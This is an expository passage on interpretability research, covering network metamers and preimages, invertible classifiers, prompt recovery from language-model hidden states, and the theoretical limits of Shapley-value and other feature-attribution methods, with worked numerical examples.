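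To make a metamer, they run a photograph through a network and record its activations $A$ at a chosen stage. They then start from white noise and adjust it by gradient descent for 24,000 steps, so that its activations $A'$ approach those of the photograph. The quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{\|A-A'\|}{\|A\|}.$$

This is close to Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method, but it omits their penalty on unnatural images, because that penalty would hide what the network itself disregards. The match is never exact, so Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it matched the photograph better than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training examples, and if the network assigned both to the same class.

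People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In an earlier laboratory pilot, people classified 88.8% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well. For most networks, metamers from the early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people could fully recognise them. Recognition then fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. All ten standard image networks showed this decline, although each network classified its own metamers as well as it classified the photographs.

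Two speech networks gave the same result. Listeners had to pick the middle word of a recording from 793 possibilities. They chose correctly for 86.3% of natural recordings in the laboratory pilot, but metamers from late stages sounded like noise.

Training networks without labels or on images with altered textures left their late metamers just as unrecognisable. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small changes designed to mislead it, made metamers much easier to recognise. Late metamers were still harder to recognise than natural images, however. Training with random changes of the same size didn't produce the same improvement. Resistance to misleading changes doesn't explain the improvement by itself, because two versions of the network AlexNet were equally resistant but one had much more recognisable metamers.

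Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet50 too. Across 219 stages of the image networks, people mostly recognised the metamers that other networks also recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of a network's invariance is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. Matching the late layers of several networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images, presumably because few noise-like images lie in every network's preimage.

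The search method also affects which members of a preimage are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search and finds images that are further from the original photograph than metamers are. For late layers of standard networks, other networks still recognise these images far more often than metamers. The noise-like metamers therefore prove that the preimage contains noise-like images, but not that most of its images are noise-like.

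If a metamer that looks like noise exactly matches a bird photograph at the late layer Grad-CAM uses, Grad-CAM draws the same map for both images, because the activations and gradients at that layer are identical. With an approximate match, the maps should still be similar. The map may correctly show which late features mattered, but it can't show what was in the corresponding pixels. Occlusion and integrated gradients start from the pixels, so they can give the two images different maps.

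### Changing the object but none of the class scores

Noise-like images are easy to dismiss because no camera would take them. Jacobsen and colleagues produced images that look much more natural, using a classifier with an exact inverse. Their network $F$ has as many outputs as inputs. The first 1,000 outputs are the class scores $z_s$, and the classification doesn't use the rest, which they call nuisance variables, $z_n$. To make a hybrid, they take the class scores from one image and the nuisance variables $\tilde z_n$ from another, and run the network backward:

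$$x_{\text{hybrid}}=F^{-1}(z_s,\ \tilde z_n).$$

For example, a network could take a picture with two regions, of brightness $r_1$ and $r_2$, and compute a score $z_s=r_2\cdot2^{r_1}$ and a nuisance variable $z_n=r_1$. The inverse is $r_1=z_n$ and $r_2=z_s/2^{z_n}$. The picture (2, 3) has a score of 12 and a nuisance variable of 2, while (1, 4) has a score of 8 and a nuisance variable of 1. Combining the score of 12 with the nuisance variable of 1 gives the hybrid (1, 6), which has the same score as (2, 3) but whose region brightnesses are closer to those of (1, 4).

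With photographs, the hybrids looked like the image that supplied the nuisance variables but had all 1,000 class scores of the other image. The classifier was reasonably accurate, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. A gradient search found similar images for ResNet-152, an ordinary network without an inverse, so invertibility wasn't the cause, although the scores matched only approximately. The evidence on photographs consists of examples, so it doesn't show how often a hybrid would convince people.

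Jacobsen and colleagues call this problem excessive invariance and blame it partly on the usual training objective. Once a few features predict the label, a network gains little by using the others. They tested this on handwritten digits with one added pixel whose position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of test digits when the pixel was missing. Such a network could give the same output for a 3 and a 7 if the pixel is in the same place. A faithful attribution would credit the pixel, which could show why so many different inputs give the same output.

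Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the digit from the nuisance variables, and trains the main network to make that prediction fail. The error rate without the pixel was 34.7%, compared with 57.1% for the same invertible network with ordinary training. On ordinary digits, images in the same logit preimage then differed in handwriting but not in digit. The preimage still contained many images, with ink in different regions because the handwriting differed.

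*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) reports that training a classifier to resist small changes can make excessive invariance worse. This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training made metamers more recognisable, because the two tests cover different parts of the preimage. A classifier that keeps its output constant under every small change will also keep it constant when a small change turns one digit into another. Metamers start from noise and can end up far from the original image.

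### Random-looking images with high scores

In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) start from a desired output, such as a high probability for the digit 3, and look for images that produce it. Their forward method begins with a random image and applies a standard root-finding algorithm, Levenberg–Marquardt, for up to 30 iterations. The method needs only the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, so it also works on transformers.

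Their backward method undoes one layer at a time. When a layer has more inputs than outputs, some changes to the inputs don't affect the outputs. These changes form the layer's null space. For the output r₁ + 2r₂ − r₃, they include (2, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Adding either one to (3, 1, 1) gives (5, 0, 1) or (4, 1, 2), and the output is still 4. The backward method adds a random change from the null space at every layer, so repeated runs produce different images.

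| Network | Inversion method | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 linear layer | Backward | 91.5% |
| 2 linear layers | Backward | 95.4% |
| 6 linear layers | Backward | 96.9% |
| ViT-tiny | Forward | 95.7% |
| DINOv3-Base | Forward | 99.8% |

The generated images all received a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit and at most 0.1 for any other. Those for the one-layer network somewhat resembled digits. The rest looked random, including those for DINOv3, the most accurate network.

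The study covers only handwritten digits, and "near perfect" means a score of 0.9 or more. Pattichis and colleagues don't report how often the searches failed. The backward method can't invert a rectifier, so it doesn't apply to most of the classifiers discussed so far. Their claim that the method generates all possible inputs for an output is too strong, because adding the same constant to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the method uses only one such constant. It also ignores directions in which the inversion would be unstable.

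Images that don't contain a 3 can also score high for "3", so a high score is poor evidence that the input contained a 3, and even poorer evidence of where the 3 was. An attribution for a real scan of a 3 can still be correct, because it describes how the network computed its score for that scan, and that doesn't depend on which other inputs get the same score.

### When only the output or an embedding is available

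Someone who has the input can apply any method from the earlier sections, provided they also have the access to the model that it requires. Without the input, they can still calculate what all inputs in the preimage have in common. Suppose brightness in the three-region picture can't exceed 3. An output of 4 then requires 2r₂ = 4 + r₃ − r₁, which is at least 1. By integrated gradients from black, region 2 therefore contributed at least 1, whatever the picture was. Region 1 could have contributed anything from 0 to 3.

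Such bounds require a description of the whole preimage, which is expensive to compute for an ordinary network. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, note that a preimage can also consist of separate pieces. They propose a model designed to make the calculation easy:

$$F(x)=\min_r\big[\beta_r+\phi_r(d_r(x))\big].$$

Each $d_r$ measures the distance from a learned centre, each $\phi_r$ is an increasing function, and each $\beta_r$ is a constant. The inputs for which the output is at most $g$ then form a union of ellipsoids. In one dimension, for example, min(|x − 1|, |x − 6|) is at most 1 when x is between 0 and 2 or between 5 and 7. This makes it possible to search the complete preimage, but only for a model of this form, so it doesn't provide the preimages of an already trained classifier.

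An embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes before its final output, usually preserves more about the input than the output does. For language models, it may preserve everything. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely have different final hidden states in a standard decoder-only transformer, which processes text from left to right. For any two prompts, random initial weights have zero probability of making the states identical, and training by gradient descent keeps that probability at zero. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

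Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all its positions. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps this token, does the same for the second state, and continues to the end. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and doesn't cover quantised models, whose numbers have been rounded to save memory.

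*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are not strictly invertible, since invertibility is not guaranteed for arbitrary inputs. The two claims are compatible because real prompts are isolated points among all the lists of numbers a model could receive, so they can have different states even if other inputs share them. The result also concerns hidden states rather than written answers. "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 1 + 3?" can both produce "4", so the question can't be recovered from the answer alone.

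### When only the likely inputs are known

Knowing how common different inputs are makes it possible to say which region was probably responsible. For a finite set of possible pictures, the probability that the input was $x$, given the output $y$, is

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,[f(x)=y]}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\,[f(x')=y]},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the picture gives that output and 0 otherwise. Suppose 4% of all pictures are (4, 0, 0), 1% are (0, 2, 0), and no others give an output of 4. Region 1 was then responsible with a probability of 80%. Averaging the attributions instead gives (3.2, 0.8, 0), which suggests that both regions contributed, although in each possible picture only one did. If the two pictures swapped frequencies, region 2 would be the likelier answer with no change in the model or the output.

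For photographs, the frequencies have to come from a learned model. Normalizing flows, which are built from invertible transformations, can represent a distribution over possible inputs. But Hess and Feuerriegel note that these flows don't provide the complete preimage as an explicit set. A sample from a flow could easily miss a rare input in which a different region was responsible for the output.

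Many reconstruction methods return a single picture. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) trains a network to turn feature vectors back into photographs, with an added reward for natural-looking output. Any natural-looking image that roughly fits a blurry first estimate earns this reward. The training data contain only one image for each feature vector, so they include no examples of how much images that share a vector can differ.

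In the example, such a network might return (4, 0, 0) every time, and it would be wrong in the 20% of cases where the input was (0, 2, 0). Running the reconstruction through the classifier wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both pictures give 4. The check confirms only that the reconstruction is in the preimage. A saliency map of the reconstruction explains how that picture produces the output, but the actual input may have produced it through a different region.

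A natural appearance isn't evidence that a reconstruction is correct. When Feather and colleagues added Mahendran and Vedaldi's smoothness and brightness penalties to their search, people recognised the metamers more often, but the activations tended to match less well. Some of the resemblance to real images therefore came from the penalties.

Knowing something about the particular input helps more than knowing which inputs are common. Both −2 and 2 have the square 4, so a network trained to recover numbers from their squares may average the two and output 0. *Inverting Non-Injective Functions with Twin Neural Network Regression* (2026) avoids this by starting from an anchor, a known input with a known output, and predicting the difference from it. For the output 4, an anchor at 1.9 leads to 2, and one at −1.9 leads to −2. The method recovers the actual input if the anchor is known to be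 close to it. But the anchor is usually the training example with the closest output, which may have the wrong sign.

### Why an invertible network still needs attribution

Even if every network had an exact inverse, attribution could still be needed. The inverse requires the complete output, including the nuisance variables, but a user normally receives only the class scores. As the hybrid images show, many inputs can give the same scores.

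Even the complete output leads back only to the input. In the two-region network, the score of 12 and the nuisance variable of 2 identify the picture (2, 3) exactly. The score, $r_2\cdot2^{r_1}$, can still be attributed in several ways, here with black as the baseline:

| Method | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 9 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.51 | 6.49 |

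The inverse gives no basis for choosing between these rows, because they all describe the same picture and the same network. The rows differ because the regions interact. Each unit of brightness in region 1 doubles the effect of region 2.

An inverse also recovers irrelevant regions as accurately as decisive ones. Suppose the picture had a third region, and the network copied its brightness into another nuisance variable. The inverse would recover that region perfectly, although changing it would never affect the score. Similarly, SIPIT recovers every word of a prompt, including any that made no difference to the answer.

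## What region scores cannot reveal about an unknown function

Region scores may not show how the output depends on the input, even when the input is known exactly. Suppose a picture has two regions, each on or off, and a network outputs 1 when exactly one region is on and 0 otherwise. Both regions are on in the picture being explained and off in the baseline. The output is 0 in both cases, so a complete method must give the regions scores that sum to zero.

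The Shapley value averages each region's contribution over the two orders in which the regions can be switched on. In either order, the first region raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second lowers it back to 0. Each region therefore contributes +1 in one order and −1 in the other, so both Shapley values are 0. Yet when both regions are on, switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

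A network that always outputs 0 has the same scores. As with the earlier two-region networks, any complete method that treats interchangeable regions equally cannot distinguish the two. Occlusion can, since it gives each region −1 in the first network and 0 in the second. But occlusion fails in other cases, such as the earlier example where either region was enough and both scored zero.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the Shapley value as dividing each joint effect equally among the regions involved. Here each region has an effect of 1 on its own, and the joint effect is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. Each region's share of the joint effect is −1, which cancels its own effect and leaves it with a score of 0.

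Region scores also depend on which quantity the method divides among the inputs. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) uses Shapley values to divide a measure of statistical dependence between the inputs and the output, and each of the two inputs to an exactly-one function gets 0.265. These scores show that both inputs matter across many examples, but not how switching off one region of a given picture would change the output.

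A region can also score zero when there is credit to divide. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs classifiers in which one input selects which of two identical functions, each with its own inputs, produces the output. In the simplest case, the output copies region 1 when a switch is off and region 2 when it is on. If all three are on, and missing inputs are on or off with equal probability, the Shapley values are 1/8 for region 1, 3/8 for region 2 and 0 for the switch. Yet the switch and region 2 together guarantee an output of 1, whatever the value of region 1. Flipping the switch alone wouldn't change the output for this input, though, so whether zero is the wrong score depends on what the score is meant to measure.

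### Why a complete method can miss local behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether an attribution shows how the output responds when one feature changes within a limited range. As an example of the inference they question, they cite a study of clinical trials which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the survival measure. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

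- A complete method is defined as before, except that the baseline output is an average over a distribution $\mu$ of baselines.
- A linear method, when the model is a sum of separate functions $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, gives feature $j$ the score it would have if $f_j$ were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For a sum of separate functions, the two properties determine every score:

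$$\Phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f_j(X_j).$$

The score therefore depends on the output at the input and over the baseline, but not on the slope near the input. Here are three functions of a single region, with a brightness of 3 and a black baseline:

| Behaviour near brightness 3 | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Output at 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
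| Falling | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three functions have a score of 2, so a positive score doesn't mean that brightening the region would raise the output. We couldn't determine that from the outputs at 0 and 3 either.

The theorem requires features that can vary continuously around the input and a baseline at least partly outside the range in question. For each behavior being compared, the class of possible models must also include functions that behave that way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Sufficiently large rectifier networks meet this condition.

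Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether the output rises or falls near the input and sees only the attribution. A test is any rule that turns the attribution into a probability of answering "falling". Its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "rising" for any model that rises, and its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "falling" for any model that falls. The theorem is

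$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no test based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix the behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling.
2. Change the function outside that range until the score equals any chosen number. In the table, changing the output at 0 from 0 to 2 would change every score from 2 to 0 without affecting the behaviour near 3.
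3. Choose a rising and a falling model with the same score. The test has to treat them identically. If it answers "falling" with a probability of 0.9, its sensitivity is at most 0.9 and its specificity at most 0.1.

The argument also applies to groups of features whose local effects add up. Bilodeau and colleagues published the theorem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

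### What the theorem leaves open

In all three rows of the table, blacking out the region lowers the output by 2. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the attributions are false, but it would be a mistake to read that number as a slope.

The guarantee also covers the worst case over a rich class of models, so it may not apply when more is known about the model. If the function were known to be linear, a score of 2 over a distance of 3 would mean a slope of 2/3. Other kinds of method may also succeed. The gradient, for example, distinguishes the three functions because its values for them are 1, −1 and 0.

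Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient detects sensitivity to a sufficiently small change, but they choose the size of the change after fixing the model. If the size is fixed first, the gradient can also fail. For example, the function $K(r-3)^2$ has a gradient of zero at $r = 3$ for every $K$, yet moving $r$ by 0.1 from there changes the output by $0.01K$, which can be arbitrarily large.

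The preprint also argues that the sign of a score is often wrong for simple models. It claims that for $ax^2-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the signs of the score and the slope differ at least a quarter of the time. However, the proof omits the average of the baseline, so it is valid only when that average is zero. The signs differ about 31% of the time when the baseline is equally likely to be −0.9 or 0.9, but only about 2% of the time when it is always 0.8, which also meets the preprint's conditions.

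Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of small images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They then tested how well the attributions predicted the direction of the change in output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to random guessing on the images.

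The image results provide little evidence about regions. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and tested ten per image, but a single pixel rarely has much effect. Their version of SHAP for images also hid groups of pixels, whereas the test changed one pixel at a time. Changing entire regions would test region scores better.

### Replies and refinements

Some later papers misdescribe the theorem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say it shows that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. But SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and the theorem is about what users can't infer from such methods.

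Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, attribute these limits to assumptions that are too general. They prove that if a method is complete and linear and gives irrelevant features a score of zero, then for smooth models and under a continuity condition, its scores must stay close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline. The scores can differ more from this product as the model's curvature increases, so they describe local behaviour when the model is nearly linear.

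One proposal is to drop completeness and keep linearity. In a two-feature example, a region's score is the average output when that region keeps its value and the other varies over its full range. Each region then scores 1/2 for the exactly-one network and 0 for the network that always outputs 0, so the new scores distinguish these two functions. But each region also scores 1/2 for a network that always outputs 1/2, so the scores can't distinguish that network from the exactly-one network.

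*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to other methods. It defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be, measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if gradients and curvature are known to be low. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. The standard is demanding because an explanation can rule out some functions without reducing the complexity of the set.

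They suggest that developers disclose such properties of a model, or give explanations that hold throughout a neighbourhood of the input. This would help with the exactly-one network. If a user knew that a function had no interactions, two scores of zero would prove that switching either region off has no effect.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model may depend on a feature even if the feature's SHAP value is zero for every example in the data. If the value is also zero for every recombination of the feature values found in the data, the model doesn't depend on that feature anywhere among those recombinations.

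Suppose the two regions of the exactly-one network are both on in half of the training pictures and both off in the other half. SHAP, which fills in missing regions from the training data, then gives both regions a score of zero for every training picture. For a recombined picture with only region 1 on, both regions score 1/2. Bhattacharjee and colleagues create such recombinations by shuffling each feature's values across the dataset before computing the scores. The drawbacks are that the model has to process unfamiliar inputs and that the guarantee covers the model's overall behaviour, not its behaviour on a single picture.

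### When correlated regions trade places

Caraker and colleagues consider a different problem, which is whether a ranking of features survives retraining. Their May 2026 preprint claims that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: it follows the order of a model's own importance scores.
- Stable: it is the same for every model in the class.
- Complete: it ranks every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

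The proof assumes the "Rashomon property", which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The conclusion follows because a single ranking can't match both models.

For example, if regions 2 and 3 are equally bright in every training picture, these two functions fit the training data equally well:

$$\max(0,\ r_1+2r_2-r_3),\qquad \max(0,\ r_1-r_2+2r_3).$$

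At (3, 1, 1) both functions give 4, but their integrated gradients from black are (3, 2, −1) and (3, −1, 2). Regions 2 and 3 swap ranks, whether the scores are ranked by signed value or by absolute value.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption, which Caraker and colleagues justify by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the scores swapped. Correlation alone doesn't guarantee this symmetry, because one of two correlated regions may show the object more clearly. They also claim that ordinary training will inevitably produce both orders, but this relies on a step they call informal.

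Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, though the main theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. Writing the proofs for Lean exposed two inconsistencies in their original axioms. The check is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but it can't show that real networks satisfy the assumption. Caraker and colleagues describe themselves as independent researchers, and their preprint names no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed.

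The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Its remedy is to average the importance scores of at least 25 separately trained models and report a tie when the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. In the example above, regions 2 and 3 would tie. The averaged scores describe a typical model, which may differ from the one in use.

### Testing the function directly

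The exactly-one network is easy to understand for anyone who can run it. An opaque mapping is a model that can be run but whose computation is unknown. Testing whether switching off region 1 changes its output takes two runs. Testing each of 49 regions separately takes 50 runs, including one for the original picture. The results apply only to the fill used, so each additional fill takes another 49 runs.

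Questions about a continuous range of changes need more runs. Suppose the output starts at 0, and the user wants to know whether increasing $p$ features by up to $\delta$ can raise it to at least $\varepsilon$ or never raises it at all. The output must also change no more than $L$ times as fast as the features, since otherwise a narrow spike could escape any finite number of tests. Bilodeau and colleagues test $n$ random points in the range and answer "yes" if the output is positive at any of them. This never gives a false "yes", and they calculate that it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

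$$1-\Big(1-\Big(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^p\Big)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the inner fraction is 0.4. A 90% chance of detection takes 5 runs for one feature, about 22,000 for ten and about 210 million for twenty. A proof also shows that no other way of choosing the points does much better in the worst case.

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed if the largest effect occurs at the edge of the range, where half of the surrounding interval lies outside it. If the effect is in a corner, the fraction drops to 0.2 for each feature, and ten features take about 22 million runs. The theorem shows that direct testing can work where attributions offer no guarantee, but such testing is practical only for a few features or a narrower question.

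### Interaction scores and their cost

One can also keep the scores and add one for each pair of regions. If $f(S)$ is the output with only the regions in $S$ visible, the interaction between regions 1 and 2 is

$$I_{12}=f(\{1,2\})-f(\{1\})-f(\{2\})+f(\varnothing).$$

| Network | Effect of region 1 alone | Effect of region 2 alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
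| Exactly one | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Together with the baseline output, these scores determine the output for all four combinations of two regions. With more regions, the interaction between two of them can depend on which others are visible. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) averages this interaction over random orders of revealing the regions, and scores each single region by its effect when it is the only one added to the baseline.

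Pair scores can miss effects that involve three regions. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly two of three regions are on, and 0 otherwise. With all three on, switching off any one of them raises the output from 0 to 1. Switching on one region alone has no effect. The interaction of a pair is 1 if the third region is off and −2 if it is on. The third region is switched on before both of the others in one third of the orders, so the average interaction is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0. All single-region and pair scores are therefore zero, as the single-region scores were for the exactly-one network.

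Researchers also disagree about how to divide effects that involve larger groups. *Faith-Shap* (2022) objects that the Shapley–Taylor index assigns too much to the largest groups it scores. For example, if three regions affect a network's output only when all three are present, and the index scores only single regions and pairs, it assigns 1/3 of the effect to each pair and nothing to single regions.

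Including larger groups quickly becomes expensive. According to *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025), a joint effect of $k$ features combines the outputs for all $2^k$ patterns of including or excluding them. Each additional region doubles the number of subsets, because every existing subset can either include it or not:

| Regions | Pairs | Groups of three | All subsets | Time for all subsets at 1,000 runs per second |
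|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.008 seconds |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 49 | 1,176 | 18,424 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 18,000 years |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

If nothing is known about the function, there is no substitute for running the model on every subset of regions, because the output for an untested subset could be anything. Approximations need far fewer runs. *SVARM-IQ* (2024) runs the model on random subsets and uses each result to update the estimates for every pair, which keeps the number of runs fixed but leaves random error. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) reduces many interaction scores to a modest number of average outputs (144 for one pair among 49 regions). This helps only if the model's structure makes those averages easy to compute.

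*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends examining single effects and selected pairs, and considering a larger group only if all the smaller groups within it have significant effects. This is sensible if interactions among many inputs are usually weak, but the rule can miss the interaction in the exactly-one network. If each region is on half the time, the average output is 1/2 whether region 1 is on or off. Neither region has an average effect, so someone following the rule would never examine the pair. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) mentions a residual that measures how far a function departs from the additive behaviour that Shapley values assume. A large residual would be a reason not to interpret a score of zero as no effect.

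### Reporting a set without dividing the credit

A method can also group regions that act together and give each group a single score. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $x_1+2x_2x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent and have mean zero. The Shapley value gives each feature 1, although changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$. The paper's method groups $x_2$ and $x_3$ and gives the pair a score of 2.

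Grouping doesn't correct the score for the exactly-one network, because the pair's joint score is still 0. It does show that the regions interact, so the user knows not to treat them separately. But if every region interacts with the others, the only group is the entire picture, and the explanation no longer singles out any part of it.

Minimal sets also depend on the question. For the exactly-one network, the smallest set that preserves the output of 0 is the empty set, since the baseline also gives 0. The minimal necessary sets are more useful. Each contains a single region, because switching off either region alone changes the output. Finding them takes three runs here, but a complete search among 49 regions could require testing most of their subsets.
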